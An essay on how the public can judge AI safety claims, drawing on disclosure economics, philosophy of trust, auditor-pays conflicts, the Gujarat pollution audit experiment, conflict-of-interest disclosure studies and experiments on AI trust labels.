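Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, found conditions under which buyers could learn a great deal without an interpreter. He imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box contains and may be vague about the number, but cannot lie. If a box is labelled "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

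The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose five developers have models worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. Each developer can prove its model's value for free or say nothing. The buyer offers each silent developer the average value of all the silent developers' models.

| Step | Value of the silent developers' models | Offer for a silent developer's model | Who gains by disclosing |
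|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | The developers at 75 and 100 |
| 2 | 0, 25, 50 | 25 | The developer at 50 |
| 3 | 0, 25 | 12.5 | The developer at 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with the buyer knowing the value of every model, including the worthless one whose maker said nothing. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. Under these conditions, a law against lying would be enough without a law compelling disclosure.

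This result is attractive to legislators because it suggests a rule that requires no technical knowledge, which is to treat every unreported test as a failed one.

### Why silence is harder to read in AI safety

Dranove and Jin (2010) review the economics in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Their first theoretical question is why sellers don't disclose voluntarily, even though the argument predicts that they will. There are several likely reasons in the case of AI safety.

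*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that a seller will disclose everything if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Someone buying a box of apples can see the size of the box, but outsiders don't know how many tests an AI developer ran, so they can't notice that it left out the worst one. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for standardised disclosures of matters such as a model's intended behaviour and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). If every developer had to complete the same form, a legislator could at least see which sections were blank.

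The seller also has to know the product's quality, and AI developers often don't. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by Dye in which bad sellers can hide among uninformed ones. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each value in the table, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The five untested developers have nothing to disclose but can't prove that. The tested developers at 50, 75 and 100 disclose their results, while those at 0 and 25 stay silent, like the untested ones. The seven silent developers' models are worth about 39 on average, so the tested models at 0 and 25 sell for more than they are worth. A law that made companies publish all their results would expose those two, but it would also give companies a reason not to test, so it would have to require the tests as well.

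Grossman limited the argument to facts that are easy to explain and verify. A doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers is hard to explain, since a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate it. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to understand but too vague to verify. Much AI safety evidence is similarly hard to explain, and OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks is vague in the same way as the doctor's claim.

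The most serious failure is probably that the buyers are not the people at risk. A firm that wants a coding assistant will pay little extra for proof that the model can't help a stranger make a biological weapon, so the developer loses few sales by saying nothing about biology, however suspicious the silence looks. Unravelling depends on somebody punishing silence, and here a government or an insurer would have to do it.

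Grossman described a second mechanism, the warranty, for cases where quality is too hard to describe. A car buyer can't judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a maker that refuses a full warranty reveals that the car is poor. Some AI companies offer something similar. Tomei and colleagues report that providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Indemnities may work for ordinary business losses, but Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, and the chance of misuse also depends on who is using the model. Nor could any company pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

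### O'Neill: openness does not stop deception

In the BBC's Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that deception is the main threat to trust and that ending secrecy does little to prevent it. Publishing more can produce large amounts of unsorted information, which helps people only if they already trust whoever sorts it. Openness can even make people less honest. Head teachers and employers write bland references when they expect others to read them, and officials play down sensitive facts in public reports.

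Decision logs and internal memos are among the few kinds of evidence about AI safety that a non-expert can follow. But if engineers knew the public would read their memos, they would probably write down their doubts less often, and the memos would be much less useful.

O'Neill also observed that trust had apparently receded while transparency advanced. This is weak evidence that openness fails to restore trust, because it relies on polls that O'Neill had questioned earlier in the same lectures. O'Neill doubted there that trust had fallen at all, because people who tell pollsters that they distrust institutions still drink the tap water and want their operations.

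The rest of the argument favours selective over indiscriminate publication. O'Neill held that people place trust well when they can trace specific claims to particular sources and run some checks on them. She also held that institutions should account for themselves to independent people with the time and experience to judge. For a developer, this would mean publishing a short list of checkable claims and letting an outsider read the memos in confidence. The outsider would still need some safeguard, such as private interviews with staff, in case the memos were written with an outside reader in mind.

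### Nguyen: experts who reason like beginners

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that O'Neill underestimated the harm transparency does. Experts often act for reasons outsiders can't follow. A skilled paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to explain why. O'Neill worried that experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent reasons the public will accept. Nguyen adds that if overseers can check those reasons, experts may limit themselves to actions they can defend in public. Or they may start to pursue the measure the public judges them by for its own sake, which does the most damage to their expertise.

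Nguyen's examples mostly involve simple metrics. The watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities by how little they spent on running costs. The measure looked sensible to donors but pushed charities to operate with too few staff. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have appeared to be failing.

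A refusal rate could have the same effect on AI developers. Legislators would find it easy to understand and compare, and a developer could raise it by making the model refuse honest biologists too. A tester might also drop a hunch about some strange behaviour in favour of a benchmark that produces a publishable number. This is probably the strongest of the philosophical objections, since publishing could do harm even when everyone is honest.

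Nguyen's distinction between transparency aimed at other experts and transparency aimed at the public is part of the answer. A developer that publishes its full methods for specialists doesn't have to justify every judgment in terms a layperson would accept. But as Nguyen points out, this won't satisfy people who distrust the whole field. In his example, a state legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless would hardly be reassured by one philosophy department's good opinion of another. Someone who thinks that AI evaluators as a group are too close to the companies is in a similar position, with better grounds for distrust.

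Nguyen also accepts intrusive oversight when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He thinks it is especially justified when the experts' knowledge covers only part of the question. The developers of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of fairness. Similarly, an AI company's engineers may know better than anyone how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. The public can reasonably demand that the company explain its choice about that risk in terms laypeople understand.

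AI safety experts cannot be judged only on results, because the worst result should never happen. Investors can judge fund managers this way because funds report returns every year. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued that fund managers do worse when investors make them explain their strategies than when investors look only at the yearly returns. Moore notes that forecasts of sea-level rise are also difficult to judge by results. Somebody therefore has to examine how the experts work, preferably somebody who understands the work.

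### John: openness that misleads

John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argued that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or even honest with the public. As Moore explains the argument, laypeople who accept a scientific claim assume that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have met those standards. Laypeople judge the institutions by a folk picture of science that is often wrong. Almassi quotes John's example of people who believe scientists should constantly encourage debate, although some dogmatism can be useful. People with such beliefs may lose trust in good science when they see how scientists really work.

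The main example is the release of climate scientists' private emails in 2009. One researcher wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another message contained a promise to keep two papers out of a major report. Moore writes that, on closer inspection, the emails showed nothing like fraud, but many readers took them for proof of it. A leak from an AI company could easily have the same effect. Angry arguments between testers about a failed safeguard might look like a scandal, even though it would be more worrying if the testers never argued.

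Being open about bad news can also lose a company trust that it deserves. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, because the public has an idealised view of science. So a developer that reports its model's weaknesses could look worse than one that hides them. The paper proposes teaching people how science works so that bad news no longer shocks them, which seems right but slow.

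Moore replies to John that hiding complications works only while nobody finds out, and only on an audience that already trusts the speaker. In the email affair, the scientists made things worse when they appeared to evade requests for information. Moore also compares the proposal to medical practice in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects the idea that experts may lie or withhold information to sustain trust.

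The argument is weaker still for companies. John had in mind scientists who simplify for the audience's benefit, but a developer deciding what the public should believe about its product would be acting partly for its own benefit. John's alternative standard is that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means letting what they want to be true shape what they say. Developers with a launch date would find this standard hard to follow, and outsiders would need to see evidence to check whether they had followed it.

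John's objection survives only as a warning against raw disclosure without anyone to explain it. The emails prompted eight investigations, including one by a British parliamentary committee whose members were not climate scientists but gave the matter more sustained attention than most people could. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) add in *Non experts* that laypeople differ in how well they judge both the content of a message and its source, so a message that informs one group may mislead another. A developer would do better to publish full methods for specialists and, for everyone else, an explanation that outsiders have checked against the full version.

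### Secrets that protect the public and secrets that protect the company

Some evidence should stay confidential for everyone's sake. A transcript in which a model supplies a missing step towards making a dangerous pathogen would give readers the same help. Details of how a classifier recognises dangerous requests would help people disguise such requests. Once test questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model handles anything else. The pathogen transcript may stay dangerous indefinitely, but a security detail needs protection only until the developer has fixed the weakness, and a test question only until the testers retire it.

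Other secrets mainly protect the company. A developer may want to hide an embarrassing score, a manager's decision to overrule the safety team, or a document that could lose it a lawsuit. Trade secrets protect the company's investment and may also keep a powerful method from less careful competitors, but a company can describe almost anything as a trade secret.

To tell which kind of secret a blacked-out paragraph contains, someone has to read it and know what attackers already know. An outside specialist has that knowledge but can't read the text, and a non-expert has neither the knowledge nor the text. Often both motives apply to the same paragraph, because a test in which the model gave real help with a weapon is the most dangerous result to publish and also the most damaging to the company. Companies therefore have a better excuse for hiding worse failures. This is another reason unravelling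 stops. Companies with an honest reason for silence make the others' silence look less suspicious, just as the untested developers did, and a legislator who treated every omission as an admission of failure would punish the careful companies.

An independent reader who sees both the full and redacted versions can confirm the reason for each omission, which makes it much harder to use redaction as cover. It also helps to publish results without the details an attacker could use. For example, a report can state that the model gave substantial help in three of forty weapons-related tasks but keep the tasks secret. The public then learns most of what matters, while an attacker learns very little. When the danger is temporary, delaying publication is better than permanent secrecy. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw in private and publish it once the maker has had time to fix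 it, and SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared after OpenAI had dealt with the weakness it described.

### What has to be public in any case

Even if all the evidence is confidential, the safety claim has to be public. The company should specify which version of the model and which safeguards the claim covers, and what result would show it to be false. Otherwise, nobody can hold the company to its word, and it is unclear what the certifier's verdict applies to. The public also needs to know who decided the remaining risk was acceptable and why, because this is a value judgment on which the company's experts have no special authority.

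The certifier's verdict should be published in the certifier's own words, with any dissent, and refusals to certify should be as visible as passes. Non-experts also need facts they can use to judge the certifier: who chose and paid it, how long it had, what it asked to see, and what it didn't get. A list of omissions should give the type of reason for each one, who outside the company confirmed that reason, and when it expires. Corrections and later failures should appear in the same place, with dates, so that people can track the record of both the company and the certifier.

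Hardly any of this would help an attacker. The main exception is a weakness the developer has not yet fixed, since merely announcing it may show attackers where to look. Publication can wait for the fix, but someone other than the developer should set the deadline.

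## Who pays the certifier: economic models and experiments

A non-expert can usually find out who chose and paid a certifier, and for most AI audits it will be the company being audited. The six companies that have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 will each hire their own. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is standard in financial accounting, credit ratings and pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

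An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because failing the client may lose it next year's fee. An auditor known to be lenient will also attract clients who need leniency. If both sides already know what the report will say, the auditor can skip most of the work and charge less. Research on conflicts of interest suggests that the resulting bias is more often unconscious than corrupt, so even an honest auditor who hopes to keep a client may give it the benefit of every doubt.

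### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

Even a certifier that never lies can have a commercial reason to tell the public very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that finds out what sellers know about their products and decides how much to tell buyers. In the markets Lizzeri studied, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

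The five developers from the unravelling argument illustrate this. Their models are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer, but now only the certifier can prove it, and buyers assume that an uncertified model is worthless. If the certifier reports exact values, no developer will pay more than its own model is worth. A fee of 50 attracts three developers and earns 150, and no other single fee earns more. If the certifier instead reports only that a model is worth at least 25, four models qualify. They are worth 62.5 on average, so buyers will pay 62.5 for any of them. The certifier can charge each developer almost that much and earn nearly 250. Even the developer with the best model will pay for a certificate that makes its model look average, because buyers would assume the model was worthless without one.

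Real certifiers often behave like this. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, the company behind the UL mark, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met an energy standard, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy cost.

A certificate that reveals almost nothing gives sellers no reason to bribe the certifier for a better one. But *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that this advantage no longer justifies vagueness once sellers can choose how good to make their products, because a certificate has to reveal something to reward effort. In the model in *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.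 The case where sellers choose quality is closer to AI, since an AI model's safety depends partly on how much the developer spends on it. If a certificate only shows that an AI model meets a low standard, a developer whose model easily meets it gains nothing more from the certificate by making the model safer.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can make them reveal everything, but a later model of credit ratings led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Together, these results don't give a clear reason to encourage more AI auditors to enter the market.

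### When clients can pick the verdict

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate investments for the companies selling them. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency gets an imperfect signal of its quality, shows the seller a proposed rating, and collects a fee only if the seller wants the rating published. Some investors understand this arrangement, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on. Bolton and colleagues admit that this last assumption is somewhat extreme.

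An agency with a bad signal will still give a good rating if

fee > probability that the lie comes to light × value of the business it would then lose

Suppose a certifier earns $1 million for passing an AI model that should fail, and has a 1% chance of being caught. It then has a financial reason to be honest only if being caught would cost it more than $100 million. Exposure can be ruinous, as it was for Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, but a small evaluation company may not have $100 million of future business to lose. The economic model also predicts more inflated ratings when more investors are trusting, when the economy is booming and when the client is large. The effect of client size should worry AI evaluators, because their few possible clients are all large.

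Better rating methods don't necessarily make raters more honest. They make a lie more likely to be discovered, but they also make trusting investors willing to pay more for investments with good ratings, which makes lying more profitable.

In this model, two honest rating agencies serve the market worse than one honest agency, even though a second agency should give investors more information, because the seller can publish the good rating and suppress the bad one. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

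The disagreement with Lizzeri comes largely from different assumptions about what the client can hide. Bolton and colleagues note that certifiers in models like Lizzeri's commit to a disclosure rule, whereas rating agencies do not. More AI auditors could therefore improve or worsen public information, depending on whether developers can suppress reports they dislike.

### What shopping does to a pass

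A developer can weaken the evidence from honest auditors by choosing which report to publish. The careful certifier described earlier passes 95% of sound safety claims and 20% of unsound ones. Suppose a developer can try three such auditors, working independently, and publishes only a pass. An unsound claim fails all three with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so it gets at least one pass about 49% of the time. A sound claim almost always gets one. The likelihood ratio for a published pass therefore falls from 4.75 to about 2.

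| Auditors the developer may try | Unsound claims that get a pass | Likelihood ratio of a published pass | Belief after a pass, from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 0.72 |

A trusting reader who sees one pass will assign the claim a probability of 0.92, however many auditors the developer tried. A reader who knows that the developer could have tried three auditors should assign it only 0.83. Readers would learn far more from the same audits if the developer had to publish all three reports. Three passes would raise the probability to about 0.996, and one pass with two refusals would lower it to about 0.04.

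The table's figures are for auditors who are equally strict and whose errors are independent. If one of the three is the lax kind that passes 80% of unsound claims, an unsound claim gets a pass 87% of the time, and a published pass is hardly evidence. If the auditors' tests overlap, a claim that fails one auditor will probably fail the next, so shopping achieves less, but second opinions are also less useful.

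A developer that repairs its model after being refused certification and then seeks another audit is not shopping for a lenient auditor, provided that the next auditor sees the earlier refusal and checks the repair. Outsiders need a record of every audit a developer commissions, made when the audit begins, to tell the two apart.

In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that sellers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but still lets sellers shop for the best one, so the researchers would also require agencies to publish every rating a seller had paid for. Sellers can still sound out agencies informally before commissioning a rating. An agency paid upfront also has less reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues add oversight of its methods.

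### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

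Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

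Rechecks at a sample of plants under the old system showed that the audits were badly inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73% were just within it (at 75% to 100% of the limit). The rechecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% just within it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

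The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. The same people, with the same training and equipment, behaved differently when someone else chose and paid them and might check their work.

These figures also give a rough idea of how strongly a pass indicated that a reading was within the limit. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they must have passed about 65% of the readings over it under the old system, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Under the new system they must have passed about 14%, a ratio of about 7. Both ratios would be lower if auditors wrongly failed some readings that were within the limit.

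Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. That is about 43 milligrams per litre for one common measure of organic pollution in water, which had a legal limit of 30. This result is less secure than the one about reporting because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters.

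The heaviest polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator used its most severe measures (closure warnings and cutting off electricity) in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but call the figures far from definitive.

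The experiment cannot show which part of the reform produced the results, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but Duflo and colleagues had no randomised comparison for that change. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and do no more work, or secretly take money from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

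A companion trial tested whether more inspections by the regulator would work as well. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues to their funder, gave preliminary results from raising inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers thought that sanctions still came too many steps after an inspection to change plants' behaviour much.

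### How far the result carries to AI

The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same smoke. No comparable instrument measures the safety of an AI model, so a regulator cannot easily check whether an auditor's overall verdict was right.

A second team could recheck narrower claims by running the same prompts on the same version of a model, searching the same logs, or confirming that the version on sale is the one the auditor tested. Surprise rechecks of one audit in five would probably catch an evaluator that had skipped the work or reported a convenient number, which was the main problem in Gujarat. They would not catch an evaluator that ran every test honestly but concluded more than the results supported. Better incentives make auditors more willing to report what they find, but AI auditors may not know how to find the danger.

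Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. If the auditor and the rechecker use the same weak test, they can make the same mistake and the auditor still earns the bonus. Auditors might also neglect hard questions that nobody can recheck, which is similar to Nguyen's worry about public measures. The regulator could avoid the first problem by planting flaws, since it would then know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar contract, in which the person paying a monitor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it.

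Random assignment needs enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of organisations that can examine a frontier model. AI auditors also need time to learn a company's systems, so assigning a new one each year would waste much of what they learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind.

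A central pool with flat fees would be the easiest part to adopt, since it doesn't require anyone to measure safety. But the experiment gives no evidence that a pool would work alone. An AI developer could still reward a friendly auditor with consulting work, a job offer or early access to its next model. The fall in pollution in Gujarat, mainly water pollution, also depended on a regulator that could cut off a polluter's electricity. A developer that expects no consequences from a bad report has much less reason to fix the problems an auditor finds.

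### Does it help to declare the conflict?

Declaring a conflict of interest takes one sentence in a report and is easier than changing who pays, which requires a law or an industry agreement. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations already calls for such a declaration. The best-known experiment on these declarations found that they could leave readers worse off, even though they should let readers discount the verdict.

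Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely and then suggested a value in writing. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the advice disclosed it to the estimator.

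| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error, high or low | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated by about $7 over their own private estimates when their conflict was disclosed, compared with about $3 when it was hidden. Cain gives two likely reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. Individual guesses were further from the truth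 with disclosure, although their average was almost exactly right because the high and low errors cancelled out.

The experiment's differences in earnings fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Participants also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain's thesis describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict of interest $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

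Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) published a house-price study of this kind in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated it. In her study, advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflicts, but disclosure had little or no effect on the guesses of the people they advised. The two studies combined, however, showed that disclosure cost those people money. The finding that disclosure makes advice more biased therefore looks fairly solid, at least in this setting, but it is less certain that disclosure harms the people who receive the advice.

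*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found in other experiments that disclosure can also reduce bias. When advisers thought people in their position were supposed to put clients first, disclosure reminded them of that norm and their advice improved, but their advice got worse when the norm was to look after oneself. It is unclear how AI evaluators would respond, since their profession is too young to have settled norms and many of them may see the developer as the client.

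Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging laboratory results apply in practice. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A reader who learns that a developer paid for an audit has a harder time judging it, because the auditor may be sincere and still biased.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling some of them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. A legislator who reads that a safeguard blocked 99% of attacks may likewise find the figure hard to ignore, even after learning who paid for the test.

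Results outside the laboratory are mostly disappointing. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, found in an experiment that disclosing authors' conflicts of interest to journal reviewers, who are experts, had no effect on their recommendations. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) found that letters about doctors' ties to industry informed patients, but concluded that disclosure was no panacea if patients were supposed to use the information in their decisions. Disclosure can also add to the pressure on the person receiving advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) describes people who trust an adviser less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to comply, because refusing would now look like an accusation.

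Disclosure may do more good by changing which conflicts people accept. An evaluator that has to declare its income from developers might turn some of it down so it has nothing to declare. The evidence from medicine is mixed. According to the research reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, including generics. A federal law hardly changed drug companies' average payment to prescribers, and they ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

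One difficulty for readers is that they can't work out from "the developer paid for this audit" how much to discount the result. A careful certifier and a lax one could both truthfully make that declaration, although a pass from the careful one is much stronger evidence. The declaration is more useful to someone who can change the arrangement. For example, an insurers' association could refuse to accept the audit until the developer agreed to an auditor the association chose.

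## Experiments on how audit labels and disclosures change people's trust in AI

Ordinary users usually see only a label or a line of disclosure. Unlike an insurers' association, which can refuse an audit it doesn't like, they can do little except decide whether to use the product. Researchers have tested how such users react to labels and disclosures on AI systems, mostly by describing a system in a few sentences and asking people how much they would trust it. These studies show fairly well what makes people trust AI, but only a few examine whether the trust was deserved.

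### Labels usually raise trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents who matched the census in age and gender. They used the existing Digital Trust Label, which a company can get if outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

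After participants saw a label, their average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Their willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. The effects were small to medium, and people still trusted a labelled system for diagnosis or hiring less than an unlabelled one for music or prices. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so part of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

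Random assignment reduces this problem, and de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) used it in three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, decided whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The third tested the detailed label on 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the estimated effect of a label, on scales from 1 to 7.

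| | First experiment, simple label | Second, simple label | Second, detailed label | Third, detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is competent | +0.95 | +2.06 | +2.63 | +0.79 |
| Feeling that the system means well | +0.84 | +1.53 | +1.97 | +0.94 |
| Intention to use it | +1.10 | +2.21 | +2.46 | +0.64 |

The first two experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, and their average age was about 28. The detailed label's effects were less than half as large in the third experiment, which used a broader British sample. This is surprising because the researchers told that experiment's comparison group outright that their system had no label, which should have widened the gap. The effect on the general public is probably closer to the one in the last column, which is under one point on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't check whether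 participants had noticed or understood the label.

In the third experiment, some participants judged systems for job and university applications, while others judged systems that recommended music and television series. The label helped about equally in both groups, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

Everyone in the third experiment also rated a second system, which had no label. People who saw a label on one system rated the unlabelled one 0.30 points lower on competence and were 0.29 points less inclined to use it. Half of the participants rated the systems in reverse order, so some judged the unlabelled system before they had seen any label. The effect may therefore be larger for someone who already knows a labelled competitor.

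People can trust a label without knowing what it covers, a problem that resembles the expectations gap in financial auditing. One of the Digital Trust Label's reliability criteria is that the provider keeps the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the label offered no accuracy figures and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Eleven said the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

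### Labels that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found, unlike some other studies, that trust seals on AI systems generally had no effect on participants' trust. However, participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the AI system more. This fits Levy's argument that people mostly extend trust they already have. A new AI evaluator that hardly anyone had heard of would gain little from putting its name on a seal. But some people may be more trusting of both institutions and technology, so a better-known issuer might not have persuaded the rest.

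The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted the auditors who issue labels to have no financial ties to the companies they check. One suggested "an NGO that runs it without any vested interest". Twelve interviews can't show how common this view is, especially as five of the interviewees were students.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger kind of evidence than a certificate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has a certain property for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases that the testers try. For example, formal verification could prove that an automated financial adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to someone who has asked for a safe one.

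The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI system presented without any information about checks, one certified by TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), a formally verified one, or a certified human.

| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Sense of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
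|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither check raised trust in the AI adviser. The question in the paper's title is whether verification might still be "decisive for investment behavior". The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified system, but the differences in average investment between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), and a rank-based test gave a similar result. Individual investments varied so widely that the study could have missed a small effect, so it doesn't settle the question.

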